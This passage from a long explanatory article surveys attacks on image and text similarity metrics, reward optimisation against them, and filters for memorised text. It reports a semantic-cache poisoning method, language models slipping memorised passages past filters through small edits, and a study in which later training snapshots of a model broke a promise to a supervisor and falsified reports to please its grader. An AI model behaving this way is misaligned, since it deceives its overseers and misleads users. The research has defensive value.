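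Small shifts can also make metrics worse at predicting whether people will notice a difference. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), which introduced PIM, reports that a two-pixel shift lowered the scores of two traditional metrics on the BAPPS just-noticeable-difference test by about 18 points. LPIPS lost about three points and PIM less than one. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) reports that slight cropping affected DreamSim less than it affected PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

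Ghildyal and Liu made LPIPS less sensitive to small shifts by redesigning its network, partly by smoothing its feature maps before shrinking them. Their version reversed only about 0.6% of its choices after a one-pixel shift. But a metric that tolerates shifts can still be vulnerable to attack. PIM tolerated shifts well but was among the metrics whose choices were easiest to reverse by warping pictures. On the CLIC pictures, small deliberate changes reversed practically all of the redesigned LPIPS's correct choices.

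### Random copies and adversarial training

Markus Kettunen and colleagues proposed one of the first defences, E-LPIPS, in 2019. It applies many random transformations to the pictures and averages the resulting LPIPS distances. A change that depends on one exact arrangement of pixels should then lose much of its effect, because most of the transformed copies no longer have that arrangement.

The random averaging in E-LPIPS has had mixed results. In Ghildyal and Liu's later tests, small brightness changes aimed at LPIPS reversed 26% of E-LPIPS's correct choices, compared with 35% for the VGG version of LPIPS. Warping, however, reversed 21% for E-LPIPS and 6% for LPIPS. E-LPIPS also did worse than LPIPS on one-pixel shifts, which reversed 5.8% of its choices. This rate barely changed with three-pixel shifts, which suggests that many of the reversals came from the random sampling itself.

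Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, object that attackers have overcome such ensembles before, since an attacker can look for a change that works on average across the transformations. They instead use adversarial training to fit the channel weights of their own metric, R-LPIPS, to human answers. On images enlarged by software, an attack lowered agreement with people from 71.4% to 58.9% for LPIPS, and from 71.8% to 63.3% for R-LPIPS.

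A defence that withstands one attack may fail against another. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger attack that lowered R-LPIPS's agreement with people on BAPPS from 72.8% to 7.0%, although it allowed changes only half as large as in the earlier test. This attack altered the reference picture, which affects both distances at once, so the two tests differ in more than strength.

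### When a metric defines what people can see

The weakness of LPIPS also affects research on other AI systems. A robust image classifier should give a picture the same label after any change that people wouldn't notice, so researchers have to define those changes. A limit on pixel differences excludes slight shifts and warps. In 2021 Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed a limit on LPIPS distance instead, and trained classifiers to resist changes within it. These classifiers also resisted some kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

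The approach depends on LPIPS giving low scores to invisible changes. Laidlaw's results suggested that people can see the difference between two pictures whose LPIPS distance is above 0.5. The R-LPIPS team found that changing each colour value by at most 0.05 could produce a distance above 0.5 for nearly every picture in their test set, although they considered the changes almost invisible. A limit of 0.5 would exclude these changes, so a classifier trained only on changes within that limit might never learn to resist them.

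Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked two of Laidlaw's classifiers, using R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit the changes. The better classifier's accuracy fell to 0.2%, from 9.8% under the strongest LPIPS-limited attack. They set the limit at 0.5 for both metrics, but the scales may not match, so the R-LPIPS limit might simply have allowed larger changes. The team judged the new changes invisible, and a test with participants could check this.

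### A guaranteed bound

Since each new attack may defeat an earlier defence, some researchers look for a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a metric from a network that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input. If f(x) is the embedding of a picture, then

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

for every change δ. LipSim scales all embeddings to length 1 and uses cosine distance, d(x, a) = 1 − f(x) · f(a). Changing x therefore changes the distance by the dot product of f(x + δ) − f(x) with f(a). The first of these is no longer than δ and the second has length 1, so the distance can't change by more than ‖δ‖. If a picture is at distance 0.30 from a protected drawing and a filter blocks everything closer than 0.50, no change to the picture shorter than 0.20 can get it through.

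The same reasoning gives a guarantee for triplets. Suppose a is at distance 0.30 from the reference, b is at distance 0.50, and the embeddings of a and b are 0.8 apart. Changing the reference by a length of 1 can alter the gap between the two distances by at most 0.8, so closing the gap of 0.20 takes a change of length at least 0.20/0.8 = 0.25.

A length of 0.25 is very small for a whole picture. Changing N colour values by one brightness level each gives a length of √N/255, so 0.25 covers about 4,000 such changes. Changing all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture by one level gives a length of about 1.5. The guarantee in the example would not cover this change, though nobody is likely to see it.

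LipSim's certified score is the percentage of triplets on which the metric agrees with people and provably can't be made to change its judgment by input changes of a given length. One version agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS triplets. Its certified score was 66.4% for changes of length 0.14, but only 23.5% for changes of length 0.42. The certified score is a worst-case bound, so real attacks usually do less damage than it allows. An attack using changes of length 2.0 reduced DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 0.9%, while agreement for another version of LipSim fell from 85.6% to 72.2%.

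The bound doesn't guarantee agreement with people. A metric that gave every picture the same embedding would satisfy the bound, since altering a picture could never change a distance, but it would be useless. LipSim's agreement with people on unaltered pictures was more than ten percentage points lower than DreamSim's. The bound also doesn't cover every invisible change, because shifting a detailed picture by one pixel can produce a large Euclidean difference. A guarantee can also hold for a wrong answer, as with the altered digits in Tramèr's experiment.

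Developers can get a similar guarantee for an existing system by running it on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and taking the most common decision. This method is called randomised smoothing, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that it is also a Lipschitz constraint. The probability of a decision, once rescaled by a standard formula, can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of change in the picture, where σ is the strength of the noise. More noise gives a stronger guarantee if the decisions stay equally consistent, but it also hides more of the picture.

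In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to perceptual hashes, short codes that platforms use to recognise altered copies of known pictures. If a fraction p of the noisy comparisons give a match, the match holds for any change shorter than the noise level σ times the normal score of p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the normal score is 1.28, so the match holds for any change shorter than 0.32. The researchers also made invisible changes to each reference picture before publication to make its copies easier to recognise.

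Across eight hashes, the two measures together cut the success rate from 98.6% to 11.8% for attackers who knew the whole system. The guarantee covered changes up to a length of about 0.3, but not cropping or rotation. Altering the reference before publication also requires control of the original, so that step wouldn't be possible for a filter for long-published drawings.

### Robust metrics in 2025 and 2026

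Croce and colleagues found that a metric can become robust without giving up accuracy, despite LipSim's loss of agreement with people. They adversarially trained CLIP before using it as a metric, then compared it with earlier metrics under an attack that could change each colour value of the reference image by up to 4 brightness levels. The figures are percentages of agreement with people.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
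|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

(The BAPPS scores are higher than those given earlier, probably because this study scored metrics against the majority answer.)

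Adversarial training raised CLIP's agreement with people even on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that people can't see, which fits Feather's finding that such training makes metamers easier to recognise. But the robust metrics still failed on most attacked BAPPS triplets. In many of these triplets, the two small patches being compared are almost equally similar to the reference, so a small change may be enough to reverse the metric's choice. *BiRQA* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training beat other forms by 2 to 10 percentage points on attacked BAPPS triplets.

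Croce and colleagues also tested a filter for sexually explicit pictures, which gave each new picture the label of the most similar one in a stored set. Attackers knew the network but not the stored pictures, and could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The attacks cut the share of explicit pictures caught from 95.6% to 5.4% when the filter used DreamSim, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% when it used a robust CLIP. Further training the robust CLIP on NIGHTS lowered its detection rate on unaltered pictures to 85.0%, so the metric that did best on a collection of triplets did not make the best filter.

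### Poisoned answers in text caches

Attackers can exploit similarity metrics for text too. Some companies reduce the cost of running language models with a semantic cache, which stores earlier questions and their answers. If the embedding of a new question has a high enough cosine similarity to that of a stored question, the software returns the stored answer without running the language model.

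An attacker can ask a common question with extra text that leads the model to a false answer. The cache stores that answer and may return it to later users who ask the common question, because the extra text moves the question's embedding only slightly. A person reading the attacker's question could see the extra text.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which harmful and harmless cache entries overlapped in cosine similarity above the cache's threshold. The highest threshold that still accepted about 95% of harmless matches blocked only 24.0% of harmful entries in the hardest of three attack classes.

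Their defence deletes parts of the stored question and remeasures its similarity to the new question. Suppose a harmful entry has a cosine of 0.92 with the new question, and deleting the extra text raises it to 0.97. A genuine paraphrase would usually become less similar if it lost some words. Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also raise the cosine when deleted, so a second test checks whether the deleted text seems to have influenced the stored answer. The cache rejects a match only if it fails both tests.

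With the same limit on false alarms, the defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of harmful entries, depending on the class of attack. In the hardest class, the share of attacks that delivered a false answer fell from 30.0% to 0.6%. Attackers who designed their questions to evade the defence succeeded at most 8.7% of the time, because text that was harder to detect usually had less effect on the answer.

Another test checked whether a better formula could block harmful entries using only the embeddings of the two questions. A classifier trained on those embeddings blocked 61.5% of harmful entries in the hardest class, while one trained on measurements from the deletion tests blocked 96.7%. The embeddings therefore contained some information that the cosine missed, but less than the text did.

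Caches also return wrong answers when nobody attacks them. At a threshold of 0.90, the benchmark treated 84.2% of the matches among real chatbot prompts, and 85.8% of those among search queries, as pairs of questions that needed different answers. The defence rejected only 3.5% of the search-query matches, so most of those errors remained. It looks for extra text in the stored question, but ordinary questions can need different answers without containing any.

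## What happens when a generator is trained or searched against a similarity metric?

An attacker changes an item on purpose to alter its score, but a developer can get much the same result by accident, by generating many outputs and keeping the one that scores best, or by training a generator to score well. Both methods favour outputs that are better, but they also favour outputs that the metric overrates. A metric's average accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't show which effect will be larger. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

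Suppose a metric's scores and people's ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest metric score among 1,000 random outputs will be about 3.2. The output with that score will have a human rating that averages only 0.7 × 3.2, or about 2.3, because part of its high score is error in its favor. Selection still helps, since only about one random output in 100 would have a rating above 2.3. But the metric overrates the chosen output by almost a full standard deviation, even though its errors across all 1,000 outputs average out to zero.

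Rare but very large errors make this much worse. Suppose one output in 500 has a flaw that adds 10 to its score, whatever its quality. Over all outputs, the correlation with human ratings falls only from 0.70 to 0.64, so the flaw would hardly show up in an ordinary accuracy test. But a batch of 1,000 outputs has an 86% chance of containing at least one flawed output, which will then get the highest score. Its human rating will average about 0.4, compared with 2.3 for the top scorer without the flaw.

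In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) modeled a score as the sum of an output's true value and an independent error. They proved that if large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold keeps rising as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare only slowly, and the true values have a much lighter tail, that average falls back to what it was before any selection.

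The errors also have to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a metric that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but as the score threshold rises, nearly all the outputs above it are middling ones whose scores are too high.

### Choosing the best output that passes

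Selection can also defeat a similarity filter that catches nearly every copy. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate pictures, of which 100 are copies of protected drawings. The filter catches 95 of the copies and blocks nothing else, so it classifies 99.5% of the candidates correctly. Five of the 905 pictures that pass are copies, so a picture chosen at random from those 905 has a 0.55% chance of being a copy.

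But many systems don't choose at random. If the software returns the passing picture with the highest quality rating, and copies rate best because the drawings they copy are good, it will return a copy every time. Improving the filter to catch 99 of the 100 copies wouldn't help, because the remaining copy would still have the highest rating.

Smaller batches reduce the problem. If 0.55% of passing pictures are copies, a batch of ten passing pictures contains a copy about 5% of the time, and a batch of 100 about 43% of the time. A copy also won't always be the top-rated picture in its batch, so a real system would probably deliver a copy less often than that. Still, a developer who measures false passes on the generator's raw output will miss the effect of selection, so the test has to use the pictures that the whole system delivers.

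### Pictures optimised against a metric

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) started with random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to match the original as closely as possible according to one of 17 metrics. The score improved substantially every time. With some metrics, including DISTS and a version of SSIM that works at several scales (MS-SSIM), this recovered the photograph, but with many others it produced a picture that looked worse than the compressed copy it had started from.

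The metrics that failed discard information, so many different pictures can get a nearly perfect score, as with metamers. One of them, GMSD, compares how sharply brightness changes at each point in the two pictures, then measures how much the result varies across the picture. If the damage is equally bad everywhere, the variation is zero, which counts as a perfect match.

The researchers then used 11 of the metrics to train networks for four practical tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging pictures and compressing them. People saw pairs of results from networks trained on different metrics and chose the better one. The table shows how well five of the metrics matched people's ratings in CSIQ, a standard collection of damaged pictures, and how often they agreed with people's choices among the optimised pictures. Guessing would give about 50% in the last four columns.

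| Metric | Correlation with ratings, standard pictures | Noise removal (%) | Blur removal (%) | Enlargement (%) | Compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.94 | 52 | 47 | 49 | 58 |
| GMSD | 0.93 | 42 | 45 | 47 | 57 |
| DISTS | 0.93 | 60 | 79 | 70 | 83 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.89 | 62 | 57 | 66 | 67 |
| LPIPS | 0.88 | 66 | 79 | 77 | 83 |

VSI and GMSD did better than LPIPS on the standard pictures but were close to chance on the optimised ones. The standard pictures contain damage such as noise, blur and compression. The optimised pictures contained new kinds of damage, which depended on what each metric overlooked. Optimising against metrics based mainly on brightness changes produced false ripples around edges, and optimising against another metric produced white dots.

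Optimising against a metric sometimes worked. People preferred the networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS for every task except noise removal, where MS-SSIM and a plain average of pixel differences did best. Ding and colleagues point out that the kind of damage also depends on the network and the starting point, so a metric that did well here could fail with a different generator.

### Close to the original or natural-looking?

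A better metric can't remove every conflict between a high score and a picture that people like. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied software that restores damaged pictures when too little information remains to recover the originals exactly. They compared the goal of low distortion, meaning that the restored picture is close to the original on average by some chosen metric, with the goal of perceptual quality, meaning that people can't tell restored pictures from natural ones.

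Suppose a damaged pixel was originally either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. Guessing grey (0.5) always gives a squared error of 0.25. Guessing black or white at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. Grey therefore has the lower distortion, although the original pixel could not have been grey. In a whole picture, the same averaging over possible originals produces blur.

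Other metrics have a similar problem, though they don't necessarily produce blur. One simple metric counts a restored picture as right only if it matches the original exactly, so the best strategy is to choose the most likely original. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy versions of handwritten digits and blank pictures. As they added noise, more of the restored pictures were blank, because blank was the most likely original.

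They proved that the trade-off exists for any distortion metric. P(D) is the smallest possible difference between the distributions of restored and natural pictures when average distortion is at most D. Raising D can only lower P(D) or leave it unchanged. For squared error, natural-looking pictures never require more than twice the minimum distortion, which is the ratio in the grey-pixel example. The trade-off tended to be milder for metrics that capture what a picture shows. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how the theory extends to compression, where the number of bits available is a third constraint.

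Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs for enlarging pictures, using six distortion metrics and a separate score for how natural the results looked. Lower distortion could go with more natural pictures among the weaker programs, but it went with less natural ones among the best. A metric could therefore match human judgments of today's generators but conflict with them once a developer trains a new generator on that metric.

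The theorem doesn't apply when the generator has the complete original, because an exact copy has no distortion and looks natural. The theorem matters most when a generator has to fill in missing detail and a drift check rewards it for staying close to an approved picture.

### Text trained for similarity

Developers also use similarity scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) rewards a language model according to the cosine similarity s between its answer and a reference text. The reward is zero if s is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s is above it. With τ = 0.8, for example, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.5.

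This kind of reward could favour the wrong edit. In the funding regulation discussed earlier, the harmless edit had a cosine of 0.96 with the original and the reversal 0.98. With τ = 0.8, their rewards would be 0.8 and 0.9, so training on such scores would push a generator towards the reversal.

Training on a metric can improve a model at first and damage it later. BLEURT is a neural metric that scores a translation against a reference translation. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), people judged that a translation model left out less of the meaning after it was trained on BLEURT. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) found that when an English-to-German model reached its highest BLEURT score in training, it often produced a few similar German sentences regardless of the English input. These sentences scored well against almost any reference.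 Training on another metric, BARTScore, produced repeated simple words. The amount of optimisation probably explains the difference between the two studies, but this is unproven because they may have trained their models differently.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model trained to write critiques like human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical critiques, and its performance on the main task fell. The researchers changed the scoring instructions to check for repetition first. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for steps that resemble those in a successful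 attempt, but counts each step of that attempt only once and in order, so repeating a step earns nothing.

### A model trained to be dissimilar

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, trained language models to lower a similarity score rather than raise it, so that they would not reproduce their training data. The models, from the GPT-Neo family, had memorised parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Kassem gave them 50-token passages from the Pile and had them write the next 50 tokens. The less their output resembled the true continuation, the higher the reward.

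One version of the reward was 100 minus the SacreBLEU score, a standardised form of BLEU that runs from 0 to 100. Another used BERTScore, which gave the best balance between dissimilarity and fluency. With the BERTScore reward, the largest model's average dissimilarity, measured by SacreBLEU, rose from 27 to 62. The number of near-copies (outputs with a SacreBLEU score of 75 or more) fell from 1,036 to 321 for that model and from 910 to 497 for a medium-sized one. The models' outputs also became less similar to the original text when the models received 100 extra tokens of context, which normally makes memorised text easier to extract.

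The models took several shortcuts during training. At first they wrote the same continuation in all capitals or all lower case, which is how models sometimes get past a verbatim filter even without being asked to. Later they changed single words or numbers, and then whole phrases. After too much training, they sometimes produced question marks or repeated one word.

Kassem reports no human judgments of the outputs. The paper measures fluency by perplexity, which is low when the model, as it was before the training, finds a text predictable. For the largest model, perplexity rose from 1.9 to 4.5. Some increase is unsurprising because memorised text is unusually predictable, but neither perplexity nor SacreBLEU shows whether a reader would recognise the source. The threshold of 75 came from other researchers, who had examined many generated texts. It may not suit a model trained to lower a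 related score, because such a model could learn to reword a passage just enough to score below the threshold. Changing the house number may be enough to protect an address, but a close paraphrase of a story may still break a rule against copying it.

### Staying close to an approved model

Kassem also limited how far training could move each model from its original version, partly to keep it from producing nothing but blank space. The usual way to do this is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible output. The penalty acts as a drift check on the model itself, with the model from before the training as the approved item. If π₀ is that model and π the new one, then

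KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that developers use this objective both for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards that software can check, such as whether an answer is correct.

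The best possible solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose the original model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, the new model gives B about 45% of the time, at a KL of 0.41 nats. If the original model gives an output zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the reward.

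However, a small KL can hide a large change in a rare behaviour. Suppose the approved model does something harmful once in a million outputs, and the new model does it once in 100. The behaviour is now 10,000 times as common, but if nothing else has changed, the KL is only about 0.08 nats, a fifth of the KL from making answer B more common.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, some new model can reach any average reward with a KL as close to zero as one likes, by making outputs with extreme rewards slightly more common. If those rewards come from the metric's errors, the outputs may be no better than before. This can't happen with light-tailed rewards, because a limit on the KL also limits how far the average reward can rise. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can keep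 improving the outputs.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for language and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13 nats but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They add that a reward with an upper limit prevents the extreme failure. Cosine similarity can never exceed 1, so a generator trained only on cosine similarity would avoid that failure, but it can still learn to produce reversals that score 0.98.

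### When the approved model is an imitation

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise another objection, one that doesn't depend on heavy tails. Developers trust the behaviour of people, and the original model is usually an imitation of people's writing, so being close to the model doesn't guarantee being close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitation takes it once in 1,000 times. A new model identical to the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. KL divergence also breaks Tversky's third axiom, that a direct route is never longer than one through a third point.

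Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts people's behaviour by combining every computer program that might explain it, with more weight on shorter programs. In an unfamiliar situation, this imitator still gives some probability to people switching to some simple new behaviour. A reward-seeking agent can therefore follow a nearly reward-maximising strategy while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small, even if people would never act that way. The divergence depends on how simply one can describe the reward and the new situation, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data. The argument shows a danger only if nearly maximal reward would be bad, and the ideal imitator is impossible to build in practice.

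Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance early on to establish a pattern in which neither side wrote anything. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral gave a high probability to more silence, so each further blank message added very little to the agent's total KL.

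With 10 nats, the agent was less consistent but still often silent. The researchers think a teacher would behave this way in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred Mixtral's own conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. No people rated the conversations. The researchers acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure the theorem describes.

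They also found that the agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations, even though the same total budget meant a lower KL per token. The average KL per token can therefore be small even when a model's behaviour has changed completely. As an alternative, they propose an imitator that asks for help when its possible explanations of people's behaviour disagree. In theory, limiting the KL from this imitator also limits the KL from the people, but no one yet knows how to build a practical version.

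The main reply to both papers is that KL penalties seem to work in practice when optimisation is modest. Developers routinely train language models on imperfect rewards and get more useful models. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that performance on a designed "true" reward rose at first as a model moved away from its starting point, and fell only later. Choosing the best of n samples gives a sense of scale. Its KL from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. A budget of 10 nats allows choosing the best of about 60,000 samples, and 20 nats the best of about 1.3 billion, so the silent teacher involved far more optimisation than the first example in this section.

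This is good evidence for using the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty is what keeps the models safe. Kwa and colleagues argue that the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because real errors probably aren't independent of true value. A developer can't determine a safe limit from the KL divergence alone, and has to have people check samples throughout training.

### Learning what the grader rewards

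In all these examples, the generator could exploit a score without representing how the scoring works. A model that understands its situation might also learn to work out what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that pursues high scores from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the behavior the developers want.

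The researchers therefore separated the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users or developers preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader, they would write in opposite styles. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still followed the grader in three of four tests.

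They then tested four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader more strongly, while their behavior in conflicts between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or use the tool to finish the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

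| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the late snapshot mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, regardless of what it believed the leadership wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The increase was clear in two of the main coding tests but smaller and mixed in two others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

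None of those tasks used a similarity metric as the grader. If the effect carries over, a model trained against a drift check could learn to keep its wording close when it predicts that it will be checked. Good scores during testing would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it predicts no check.

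## Do similarity filters stop generators from copying?

Generators sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, such as a page of a novel, a photograph or somebody's address. Kassem tried to prevent this with further training, but a developer can also filter the output without changing the model. The simplest text filters block exact matches. In 2022 the programming assistant GitHub Copilot offered an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching public code for about 150 characters.

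In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter, MemFree, to find out how much exact matching can achieve. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If a token would complete a ten-token sequence in MemFree's index, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses from the rest, so the output can never contain an indexed sequence.

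The index covers every ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in the Pile, the text collection that Kassem also used. The researchers stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. The index takes up 1.6 gigabytes, while the Pile takes up more than 800. The researchers left out rarer sequences because models mostly memorise repeated text. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a passage that occurs only a few times in the Pile, even if the model has memorised it well.

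The researchers gave GPT-Neo models the same task Kassem used, continuing 50-token passages from the Pile. MemFree made outputs that would have been close copies less similar to the true continuation, and had little effect on the similarity of other outputs. But some outputs stayed very close. When MemFree blocked the exact text, the models, without being asked to, misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or replaced "and" with "&", and then continued with the memorised passage. After one altered token, the memorised text was often still the most probable continuation. Copilot's own filter similarly missed memorised code that had different capitalisation, small errors or different spacing. It also missed memorised code when users asked for it in another style.

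A model can satisfy the ten-token rule with few changes. If it alters the first token of a memorised passage and every tenth token after that, no ten-token sequence from the passage remains intact. In a 50-token passage, that means changing five tokens and leaving 45 as they were.

Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies as well as exact ones by treating an output as memorised if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75. Without MemFree, this measure found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may count too many passages or too few, since people might not call all of them copied. They also say people would see the models' altered copies as nearly identical to the originals, but they did not test this with raters.

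The threshold is easy to cross. The copy with five changes has a BLEU score of about 0.76, so it only just counts as memorised. A sixth change, halfway between two of the others, lowers the score to about 0.71, so the passage no longer counts, although 44 of its 50 tokens are the same. However, many of the near-copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers, which readers may not think of as copied writing.

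### Near-copies in larger models

The largest model in the MemFree experiments had six billion parameters. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured near-verbatim copying in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but these are also older than the models behind current products.

Researchers had usually given a model the start of a training passage, taken its most likely continuation and checked for an exact match. Most products choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a copy on one attempt and something else on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore measure the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, writes something within an edit distance of five tokens from the next 50. They call a passage extractable if this probability is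 at least one in 1,000.

Nobody can calculate this probability exactly, because there are too many near-copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Estimating the probability by sampling is slow, since a reliable estimate for a passage at the 0.001 threshold takes about 100,000 samples. The researchers instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are within five edits of the passage. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The result is a lower bound, because any near-copies missed by the search would add to the total.

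For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly and at least a 72% chance of reproducing them exactly or nearly so. A filter that blocked only exact copies would still have let a near-copy through on at least 57% of attempts.

The team tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It could reproduce 1.42% of them exactly, or 2.57% if near-copies counted. Both rates were close to zero for Wikipedia passages from after the training data ended, so the method seems to detect memorised text and not just predictable text. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-copies added 1,606 extractable passages, more than a third of the total of 4,324. The model had no chance of producing 1,289 of the added passages exactly, because it could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each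 step, and at some point the original token was not among them. In one case, the usual near-copy differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash. Counting near-copies added only 76 passages for the smallest Llama 2 model, so exact matching missed far more in the larger model.

No one asked readers to judge these near-copies, but five edits in 50 tokens is a strict limit, and most of the differences were in spelling, punctuation or minor grammar. Edit distance works better for detecting copying than for comparing meaning, because adding "not" to a sentence in a page copied from a novel reverses the meaning of the sentence, but the page is still a copy.

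Paraphrase is harder to catch. A generator could retell a chapter scene by scene in new words, and the result would share few ten-token sequences with the book and be hundreds of edits away from it, but readers might still recognise it immediately. Ippolito and colleagues point out that plagiarism-detection software has long checked for shuffled and reworded passages as well as exact ones, and they suggest adapting its methods. A filter based on sentence embeddings could also catch some paraphrases, but it would tend to block original texts on the same subject, because those embeddings depend so much on topic.

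### Finding copied pictures

Even a close copy of a picture may differ from the original in every pixel, so exact matching is of little use for images. Copy detectors compare embeddings instead. One of the most widely used is SSCD, a network trained to give a picture and its altered versions (cropped or recoloured, for example) similar embeddings. Its score is the cosine similarity between two pictures' embeddings.

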